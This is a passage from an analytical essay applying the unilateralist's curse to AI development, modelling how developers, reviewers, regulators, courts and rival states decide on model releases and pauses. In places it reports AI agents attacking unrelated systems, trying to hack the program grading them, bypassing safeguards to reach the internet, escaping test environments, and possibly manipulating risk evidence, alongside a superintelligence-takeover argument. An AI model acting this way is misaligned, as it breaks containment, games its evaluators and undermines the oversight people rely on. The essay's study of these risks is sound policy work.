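Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a far stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses humanity at almost every mental task), it will kill everyone. In their view, developers can't reliably choose such a system's goals because they grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece. If the goals were wrong, they argue, people couldn't stop the system and wouldn't get a second try.

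The claim combines two premises, that one builder is enough and that the true value of building is far below zero. Someone who accepts the first premise but thinks a careful builder would do enormous good has a reason to hurry, so that the right developer gets there first. The word "anyone" in the title excludes that view, because it implies that the outcome is the same whoever builds the system. Someone else could agree that a superintelligence would have terrible goals but expect other people, perhaps with AI systems of their own, to contain it. Building one would then be a serious mistake, but a single developer couldn't decide the outcome for everyone.

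If both premises are true, the bell-curve model seems somewhat reassuring. With five naive actors and σ = 1, the curse makes an action with V = −5 about five times as likely as it would be with one actor, but the chance that any of them takes it is still only about one in 700,000.

However, this depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors, not on how many people would die. If σ is also 5, the chance that somebody builds the system rises to 58 percent. With heavy-tailed errors, the chance is 9 percent even when typical errors are small. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that developers badly misunderstand what they are building, which would make the errors very large.

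Someone who accepts their conclusion because of the unilateralist's curse must therefore believe both that the danger is extreme and that capable people can easily miss it. If the danger were hard to miss, almost all careful developers would hold back, and anyone who went ahead would probably have a reason other than underestimating it.

### Private gain

Profit is one such reason. A developer that profits from an action may take it while believing that it does some harm. Suppose that the profit makes each developer willing to act on any estimate above −0.5 instead of above zero. For an action with V = −1 and σ = 1, the chances are:

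| | One actor | Any one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on an estimate above 0 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Acts on an estimate above −0.5 because it profits | 0.31 | 0.84 |

For a single developer, the profit raises the chance of the action about as much as adding a second naive actor would. With five developers, the danger comes more from letting any one of them act than from the profit, but the two together make the action very likely.

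Sharing information does much less to counter the profit motive than to counter error. If the five pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance that they go ahead would fall to 1.3 percent without the profit but only to 13 percent with it. Better information can even make a harmful decision more likely. If V is −0.4, a lone developer with the same profit goes ahead 54 percent of the time when σ is 1 and 84 percent when σ is 0.1, because the harm is small enough for it to accept and a more accurate estimate makes it more likely to recognize this.

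Developers who release weights have commercial reasons for doing so. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines and spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds that American limits on chip exports make this strategy more attractive to Chinese developers, who can still sell access themselves.

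Developers can also cite principle or reputation as reasons for a release. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that OpenAI wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" when it released gpt-oss, though it kept its most valuable technology private. A release that benefits its developer can still be good for everyone, but outsiders can't tell from the release alone how good the developer thought it was.

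Companies that earn money from closed models have the opposite incentive. Suppose four such companies would release weights only if their estimate is above +0.5, while a fifth would do so if its estimate is above −0.5. There is then a 48 percent chance that at least one of them releases a model with V = −1. This is lower than with five naive actors, and most of the risk comes from the fifth company.

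### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The expectation that others will catch up is a weaker argument for going ahead than it sounds, even though developers often have good grounds for it. According to Samaa TV, Moonshot launched Kimi K2 on the same day in July 2025 that OpenAI announced the delay to its open model.

Let q be the chance that somebody else takes the action if this developer doesn't. If it makes no difference who acts or when, the developer's own choice changes the expected outcome by

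(1 − q) × V

When V is −1, σ is 1 and there are four other naive developers, q is 0.50, so the average harm from acting is 0.50 instead of 1. With nine others, it is 0.21. A larger q can make the choice matter less, or not at all, but it can't make a harmful action beneficial.

The argument that someone else will act anyway becomes dangerous when combined with private gain. A developer that would gain 0.5 from an action that does harm worth 1, and that weighs its own gain equally with the common good, should refuse if no one else would act. Once it thinks the probability that another developer will act anyway is above one half, its gain outweighs the harm it expects to add. If five developers all reason this way, each can go ahead because it expects the others to, even though they all know exactly how harmful the action is and none would have done it alone. This is a coordination failure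 rather than the unilateralist's curse, and the obvious remedy is a joint pause, if they can agree on one.

The "someone else will" argument also conflicts with how a careful actor reasons. Such an actor considers only the cases where nobody else acts. In those cases the argument's premise is false, and the other developers' restraint is evidence against acting, at least if they held back for the common good.

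A more persuasive version is that the other developer would do it worse. Suppose that a developer's own release would be worth −1, a rival's −3, and the rival has a 50 percent chance of releasing if the developer holds back. Holding back is worth −1.5 on average, so releasing is better if it stops the rival. Releasing open weights often won't stop the rival. If the rival's chance stays at 50 percent and attackers use whichever model is more dangerous, releasing is worth −2 on average, and holding back is better.

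The effect of withholding a model often depends on how soon someone else will release a similar one. The full title of the *OpenGPT-2* post includes the words "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", which treats easy replication as a reason to release. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. It predicted that Mythos's abilities would soon spread to others and gave this as a reason to put them to defensive use urgently, in a passage quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. If a rival is five months behind, an early release causes up to five months of extra harm. Holding back gives defenders those months to prepare, though the delay is worth little if nobody uses it.

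### The case for a wide freedom to release

For most models, letting developers release the weights probably does good. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

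Letting any one developer release a model does no net harm if the average release is neutral or good. It also protects the public from a developer that is too cautious or that profits from keeping a useful model closed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* asks opponents of an action to point to the specific harm. By that standard, OpenAI had a weak case for withholding GPT-2, while Anthropic had a much stronger one for withholding Mythos Preview.

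But a good average can hide the risk of a rare disaster. Even if developers had released a hundred comparable models without a disaster, the chance of one could still be as high as 3 percent per release. At that risk, releases would do more harm than good on average if a disaster did more than about 32 times as much harm as a harmless release does good. Past releases are also a poor sample of future ones, because earlier models were less capable.

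The case for freedom to release is therefore strongest for a model that adds little to what people can already download, which OpenAI tried to show was true of gpt-oss. A developer whose model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability has less reason to rely on the average and should ask for stronger evidence before acting, as any careful actor does under the any-one rule. GLM-5.3 would have had to meet that stricter standard, since no earlier open model had done as well in Irregular's tests.

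## AI decisions that one actor can block

A developer who holds back from a dangerous project can't stop another from going ahead, so the obvious remedy is for all developers to hold back together. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Any capable developer or state can defeat a joint pause by continuing alone, so the any-one rule applies, even though each actor seems to hold a veto over the pause. When continuing is worth −1 and σ is 1, five naive developers would all keep to the pause only 42 percent of the time.

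When one company can prevent a pause by continuing, the problem is that nobody can veto its decision to continue. Saying that the company can "veto" the pause may lead people looking for a remedy to conclude that vetoes over AI are too strong.

### Promising to pause if the others do

A developer may want to pause but fear losing customers to its rivals. A promise to pause only if the others do removes this fear. In the earlier example of five developers with a profit motive, the chance that at least one takes an action worth −1 was 84 percent. If all of the profit came from getting ahead of rivals, conditional promises would lower that chance to 58 percent. The remaining risk is that the most optimistic developer may think continuing is good for everyone and refuse to sign. To reduce that risk, the developers would also have to share their estimates of the action's value.

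The two companies that have published the most about slowing down both stress the problem of competition. OpenAI's leaders wrote that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Anthropic took the first step of his three-step plan alone, by promising outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second step requires cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and some forms of it need government support because they are legally difficult. The third also requires cooperation from authoritarian governments.

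Neither company wants to stop AI development altogether. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, though with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be safe. That promise depends on Anthropic's own estimate of the danger, not on what rivals do.

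The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies to binding rules. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on safety controls, independent audits and board oversight, which Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, describes as voluntary and not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The two countries could use a hotline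 to share information about V, but it would not commit either of them to stop.

### Knowing whether the others have stopped

A conditional promise depends on the parties' ability to check on one another. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone.

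Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that it reflects only the first stage of training and misses the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Pachocki also admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good as one measure among several.

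Poor measurements can end a pause even if nobody cheats. Suppose five companies check on one another every three months, and each check has a 1 percent chance of wrongly indicating that a given company has broken the agreement. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45 percent. If every company has promised to pause only while the others do, one false alarm could lead all five to end their pause. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help, since they could investigate from inside a company before its rivals concluded that it had cheated.

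### Who can stop a developer that wants to continue

A true block works on a developer that hasn't agreed to anything. The table compares four kinds.

| Block | Who holds it | Whom it can stop | What gets past it | What the holder cares about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | A few suppliers and their governments | Developers who need new chips | Chips already sold, smuggling, home-made chips | Mostly national advantage |
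| Government approval | A government or regulator | Developers who operate under its laws | Foreign projects, weights already online | Public safety, security and politics |
| Court order | A judge, once somebody sues | The defendants | Everybody else | What the law requires |
| Sabotage | A rival state | Projects it can find and reach | Hidden or well-defended projects | Its own security |

None of these blocks is complete. A government that could stop every developer within its borders would still face the any-one rule abroad.

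Chip supply comes closest to giving one actor a worldwide veto, because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies that each handle a different stage of production. The Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the best chips. If either company refuses to sell, or its government forbids it to, new supply stops. This doesn't affect the chips that developers already have, and American export limits didn't keep Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3.

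Export controls also stop only other countries. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks cooperation with China on safety, and he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, which would tighten them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports the bills and says that America's advantage is large enough for it to take reasonable precautions. A country that restricts chip exports in this way is protecting its lead, which may or may not be good for everyone. The controls would work as a pause only if the country used the extra time to slow down its own developers.

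### What government approval would change

No American authority or auditor has to approve an AI model before its release. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers show the government their most capable models early but doesn't require them to. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on developers to report on themselves. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of whether developers keep their own safety commitments. A state can fine a developer, and an auditor can harm its reputation.

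The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a veto. Article 93 lets the European Commission tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, although the Act doesn't require approval in advance. This can work when people use a model through a controlled service, but not when they have already downloaded its weights.

In practice, the American government can already block access to AI models in another way, through export controls. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company said that an export-control directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique involved minor, already known flaws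 that other public models could also find.

If Anthropic was right, the directive blocked a product without removing the danger, and the vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence lost it along with everybody else. But Anthropic was defending its own products, and the government may have had information that it didn't share.

Amodei now wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland still supports the power because the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own activities in the public interest.

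The model gives some support to this view, even if officials are no wiser than developers. Suppose any one of five naive developers can propose an action, and it goes ahead only if every approver also estimates that its value is above zero. All errors are independent, with σ = 1. The last column shows the payoffs for μ = 0 and τ = 1.

| Approvers | An action worth −1 goes ahead | An action worth +1 doesn't | Average payoff |
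|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 0.01% | 0.211 |
| One | 9% | 16% | 0.300 |
| Two | 1.5% | 29% | 0.285 |
| Three | 0.2% | 40% | 0.258 |
| Five | less than 0.01% | 58% | 0.211 |

Adding one approver greatly improves the result, making it slightly better than that of a single actor deciding alone, who earns 0.282. Adding a second approver makes the average result worse, and with five approvers the whole gain is lost. The best number of approvers would be higher if bad actions were more common than good ones, or if they did more harm than good ones did good.

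Lawmakers can easily add approvers without meaning to. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further. State audit and reporting requirements would not create vetoes. But if several states could each block a model, and developers couldn't separate users by state, each of those states would become an approver for the whole country. Similarly, a rule about foreign nationals in June cut off Americans too.

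Whether every developer needs approval matters as much as how many approvers there are. If one of the five developers can act without approval, the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 rises from 9 to 23 percent, and most of that risk comes from that developer.

### Courts and saboteurs

A judge can stop a developer that no regulator has power over, but only if somebody sues. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the nonprofits win, the order will bind those five companies but not their Chinese competitors. Other plaintiffs want to block a single product. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental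 overdose, for example, want a court to stop OpenAI from operating ChatGPT Health until an independent party has evaluated it.

Courts decide whether a defendant has broken a law and what remedy the law allows, not whether an action is good for the world, so a harmful project may be legal and a beneficial one illegal. Courts can also block regulators. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law after Elon Musk's company xAI asked for an injunction. Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one the next month.

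Of the four blocks, only sabotage requires neither a law nor a supply chain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state would try to stop a rival from using AI to become dominant. It could disrupt the rival's training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage states from seeking dominance through AI.

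If several states could reliably sabotage one another's projects, none of them could build superintelligence unless the others tolerated it. The decision to continue, which any one state could otherwise make alone, would then require all of them to agree.

The states holding this veto would be bad judges of the common good, however. A state that fears being dominated has the most reason to sabotage a project that is about to succeed, and it may fear a rival's safe success more than a likely failure. If states sabotage the better projects, their judgement no longer adds to the payoff as it did under the any-one rule, and the group could do better by blocking projects at random. A state could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and start a war over it.

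### What a mistaken block costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and uses his father's death to illustrate the harm of not building it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent one in twenty of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about three million more deaths. This estimate is only an illustration, since nobody knows how soon such treatments will come or how much a delay in research would delay treatment for patients.

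A delay can hold up safety research too. Amodei thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this argument, a veto in 2023 would have delayed AI's benefits, and researchers would have learned little about its dangers. They could learn a lot during a slowdown now, because today's models give them plenty to study.

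However, someone could always say that the next model will be more informative than the current one, and by the time a model shows the most serious dangers, it may be too late to study them safely.

Another problem is that the most careful developers are the most likely to obey a voluntary limit. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage to their competitors. If a less careful company takes the lead as a result, the average release may become more dangerous.

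The voluntary delays have been short so far. Anthropic's lasts at least six weeks, which Amodei said the company would use mainly to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In Lifland's forecasting model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

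Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If it also delayed medical benefits by about four months, it would lead to about a million deaths in the illustration above. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period itself, which Lifland expects to add about four weeks of delay if the company keeps to it throughout the fastest period of progress.

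### When the harm is permanent

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers these delays far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, without knowing where the edge is. He argues that driving a bit more slowly doesn't make this safe, and that the driver needs to stop the car.

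The argument is strongest if a disaster we can't recover from could be close. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could perhaps recover from that, but not from a superintelligence that nobody could control.

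People who make this reply sometimes add that a pause is reversible and a catastrophe isn't. This is only partly right, since delay can do permanent harm too. But the losses from a pause grow by roughly a year's worth for each year of waiting, and people can stop that growth by ending the pause, whereas a catastrophe could take away all the later years at once.

We can measure the loss from a catastrophe in years of AI's benefits. If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If it would be as bad as losing 1,000 years, the reduction only has to exceed 0.1 points. People who care mainly about those alive today will tend to choose the smaller figure, and people who give weight to future generations will tend to choose a much larger one.

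They also have to know how much a year of waiting would reduce the risk. Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could reduce it greatly. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

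In Häggström's analogy, one car has one driver, who can stop it. The situation Lifland describes is more like several cars, with everyone a passenger in all of them. Stopping one car still helps if it was in front or if doing so persuades the other drivers to stop, but otherwise it mainly changes which car reaches the edge first.

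## Several developers with internal vetoes and shared errors

Most people who review AI models work for one company and can stop only that company, whereas a government approver can stop every developer in its country. If one company's reviewers refuse, a rival whose reviewers approve can still go ahead. So the any-one rule applies between companies, and something close to the all-must-agree rule applies inside each. Sah and Stiglitz compared the two rules in their pure forms, but they remarked in a footnote to their 1988 paper that an economy with many firms is roughly a mixture of this kind, "a polyarchy of hierarchies".

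### Three reviewers in each of five companies

Suppose that each of N developers can take an action, and that each has k reviewers who must all approve it. If one reviewer approves with probability p, all k approve with probability p^k, which takes the place of a single actor's chance of acting in the earlier formula. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p^k)^N

With σ = 1, a naive reviewer approves an action worth −1 about 16 percent of the time and an action worth +1 about 84 percent of the time. The table gives the results for five developers with independent errors. The last column is for μ = 0 and τ = 1.

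| Reviewers in each company | An action worth −1 happens | An action worth +1 happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 99.99% | 0.211 |
| Two | 12% | 99.8% | 0.335 |
| Three | 2% | 98.9% | 0.363 |
| Four | 0.3% | 96.9% | 0.358 |

A company with three reviewers approves the harmful action 0.4 percent of the time and the useful one 60 percent of the time. On its own, that company is too cautious, since it rejects two in five useful actions. With five such companies, the chance that at least one takes the useful action rises to 98.9 percent, while the chance that at least one takes the harmful action rises to only about 2 percent.

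Neither rule does nearly as well alone. The harmful action would happen 93 percent of the time if any one of the same fifteen people could act, and if all fifteen had to agree, they would block the useful one 93 percent of the time. The fifteen would do better than the mixture by averaging their estimates, which would earn 0.386, but the mixture doesn't require rival companies to share any information.

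Internal reviewers also block the useful action far less often than a single approver with power over every company. That approver cuts the chance of the harmful action from 58 to 9 percent but blocks the useful one 16 percent of the time. Adding a second reviewer inside each company cuts the chance of the harmful action from 58 to 12 percent and blocks the useful one only 0.2 percent of the time, because a mistaken refusal in one company doesn't bind the other four.

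### One developer with a single reviewer

That advantage disappears if one developer is careless. Suppose four developers keep three reviewers each and the fifth drops to one. The chance of the harmful action rises from 2 to 17 percent. Adding reviewers at the other four can't bring it below 16 percent, because the fifth doesn't need their approval. In this example, one developer with a single reviewer creates as much risk of the harmful action as about 43 developers with three reviewers each.

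A company has only as many vetoes as it has people who can actually refuse. If a chief executive can overrule two of the three reviewers, the company has at most two vetoes, the executive's and the remaining reviewer's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a related reason for changing the company's commitments. Earlier versions promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version drops that promise because, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Some of Anthropic's commitments now apply only when it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same.

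The model supports part of this argument. A careful developer can't make up for a careless one, but it can make things much worse by copying it. If the other four companies also dropped to one reviewer, the chance of the harmful action would rise from 17 to 58 percent. Anthropic's argument also assumes that a careful developer at the front of the field can do safety research that a careless one wouldn't, which the model leaves out.

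### How many developers there are

Estimates of the number of developers in 2026 range from three to dozens, depending on the capability required. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares five leading developers by computing power. At the end of 2025, they ranged from OpenAI, which used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which used about 0.6 million.

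The number can change within weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that six developers had a model above 50 on its index by mid-July, up from two in early June. Two of the six, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, are Chinese. Google wasn't among them. Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked it seventh in September, less than three months before Gul put it in the top three.

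If each developer has one reviewer, going from three developers to six raises the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from 40 to 65 percent. With three reviewers each, the chance rises only from 1.2 to 2.4 percent. For twenty developers, it is 97 percent with one reviewer each and 8 percent with three. So the number of developers matters much less if all of them have good internal reviews, although one careless newcomer would undo most of that benefit.

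The number of developers with a particular dangerous ability starts at one and grows as others catch up. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In hacking, the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Long leads have become rare. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

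During such a lead, any of the leader's reviewers can block an action for the whole world, at least if the action needs the new ability, so the best number of reviewers is smaller. When μ = 0 and σ = τ = 1, a lone developer gets 0.282 with one reviewer and 0.257 with three, whereas five developers do best with three each. A company that reviews its models strictly because it has rivals may therefore be too strict while it is ahead. But strict review is right even for a lone leader if most of the actions a new ability makes possible are harmful.

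### Who can refuse inside a company

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, has the power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told reporters in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until the company had taken certain precautions. According to Fortune (2025), he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

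Kolter has since answered that question under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring, quotes his testimony that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more data caused delays at other times, and Kolter said nobody had pushed back. A delay is a milder veto than a final refusal, since the company can fix the problem and ask again.

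Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the board's members, to approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. The extra veto therefore applies when the company argues, in some form, that someone else will do it anyway, and a company with something to gain is most likely to fool itself when it makes that argument.

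These arrangements require some decisions to pass at least two reviewers, but not every decision that can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing unreleased models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs or had any part in these decisions. If staff could decide alone to continue, that decision had only one reviewer, even if a release had more.

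A company can also rewrite its own rules. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities in areas such as hacking. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI law and European rules. OpenAI can be penalized in California for breaking the second framework, but Not For Private Gain points out that this framework omits the commitment to stop.

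### What happens when reviewers make the same mistake

Mixing the two rules works well partly because the reviewers' errors are independent. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon showed how to build an almost perfectly reliable circuit from unreliable relays by repeatedly nesting one arrangement of relays inside another. Sah and Stiglitz apply the idea to committees made up of committees. They add that perfection would take an infinite number of reviewers, which no organisation can have. It would also require the parts to fail independently, because no arrangement of relays helps if a single event, such as a thunderstorm, makes them all fail.

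Suppose each reviewer's error combines a part that all reviewers share with a part that is their own. The shared part might come from a danger that the companies' common test misses. The total noise stays at σ = 1. The next table gives the chance that at least one of five developers takes an action worth −1.

| Share of the error variance that all reviewers have in common | One reviewer each | Two each | Three each |
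|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 12% | 2% |
| Half | 41% | 18% | 10% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 16% |

When each developer has one reviewer, shared errors make the harmful action less likely because the developers disagree less often. With three reviewers each, shared errors make it more likely because the second and third reviewers tend to miss whatever the first missed. When half of the variance is shared, having three reviewers per developer also makes the group miss the useful action 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

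Voting doesn't remove a shared error either. If half the variance is shared, the average of a million estimates still has an error of about 0.7σ, and a group that acted on it would take the harmful action 8 percent of the time. To do better, the group needs new evidence from someone who relies on different sources.

The chance of the harmful action also depends on which reviewers share errors. If the three reviewers in each company share half of their error variance with one another but none with reviewers elsewhere, the chance is 16 percent, which is worse than the 10 percent when everyone in every company shares the same half. This is because shared errors within a company weaken its veto, while independent errors between companies do nothing to reduce the curse. If the three colleagues share their errors completely, they count as one reviewer, and the chance returns to 58 percent.

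Real companies may be closer to this bad case than their formal rules suggest. OpenAI says its leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff to help them oversee the company. If the committee knows only what management tells it, it will probably miss anything management overlooked.

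### What the companies have in common

Developers learn a lot from one another. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Some also use distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI asks whether copying helps weaker developers catch up, but copying could also spread mistakes. If a popular training method had a hidden flaw, many models would share it, and people who had learned the method the same way might all fail to look for it.

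Shared tests carry the same risk. In September Artificial Analysis changed how it grades a coding test, so that slow but correct programs no longer count as failures. The old grading misled everyone who used the score in the same way, by making models look less capable than they were. Underestimating a model is the dangerous error when a developer is deciding whether it is weak enough to release. An outside evaluator who worked for several companies could also give them all the same blind spot. Outside evaluators are still worth using, because a company that relies only on its own staff has the worse problem of errors shared among colleagues.

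The summer's incidents suggest that some errors are shared. Besides OpenAI's agents, models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems after their developers accidentally left them with access to the outside world. At least three companies wrongly believed that their test environments were sealed. They may have picked up the same habits from one another, or sealing off a capable model may be harder than anyone expected. Either way, one company's confidence was poor evidence that another's was justified.

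AI may become the largest source of shared error. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its important development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, including behaviour by the AI systems themselves. It also warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the work behind risk assessments, and people will then have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Errors from manipulated evidence wouldn't average zero. If AI tools made every reviewer's estimate one σ too high, the chance that at least one of five developers with three reviewers each takes an action worth −1 would rise from 2 percent to about 49 percent, even if the rest of the reviewers' errors were independent.

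### Why risk estimates are a poor measure of noise

Published estimates of the probability of extinction from AI vary widely, from 20 percent to 0.12 percent between the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but this spread doesn't show how noisy estimates of V are. Someone can be very worried about AI without thinking that a particular release changes much. Suppose one company's leader puts the risk at 20 percent whether or not the company releases a certain model, and another puts it at 0.12 percent without the release and 0.14 percent with it. The second leader has more reason to oppose the release, although the first one's estimate of the total risk is more than a hundred times as high. Two people who both say 20 percent can also disagree sharply about a release, if one thinks it will help safety research and the other thinks it will speed up a race.

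People who agree on all the probabilities may still disagree about what to do. Suppose a release would bring AI's benefits forward by a month and add 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The release is worth it for someone who counts a catastrophe as 50 lost years of benefits, but not for someone who counts it as 1,000. Neither has made an error, and more evidence might not bring them closer to agreement. A vote between them would settle whose values determine the decision.

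Differences in values therefore make public disagreement overstate σ, while shared errors make it understate σ. A company could get a better estimate by agreeing on a scale for benefits and harms, then asking its reviewers to judge the same release separately before they discuss it. To find out how much error the reviewers share, the company would have to compare their answers with what happened after the release, or with the judgement of somebody who had run different tests.
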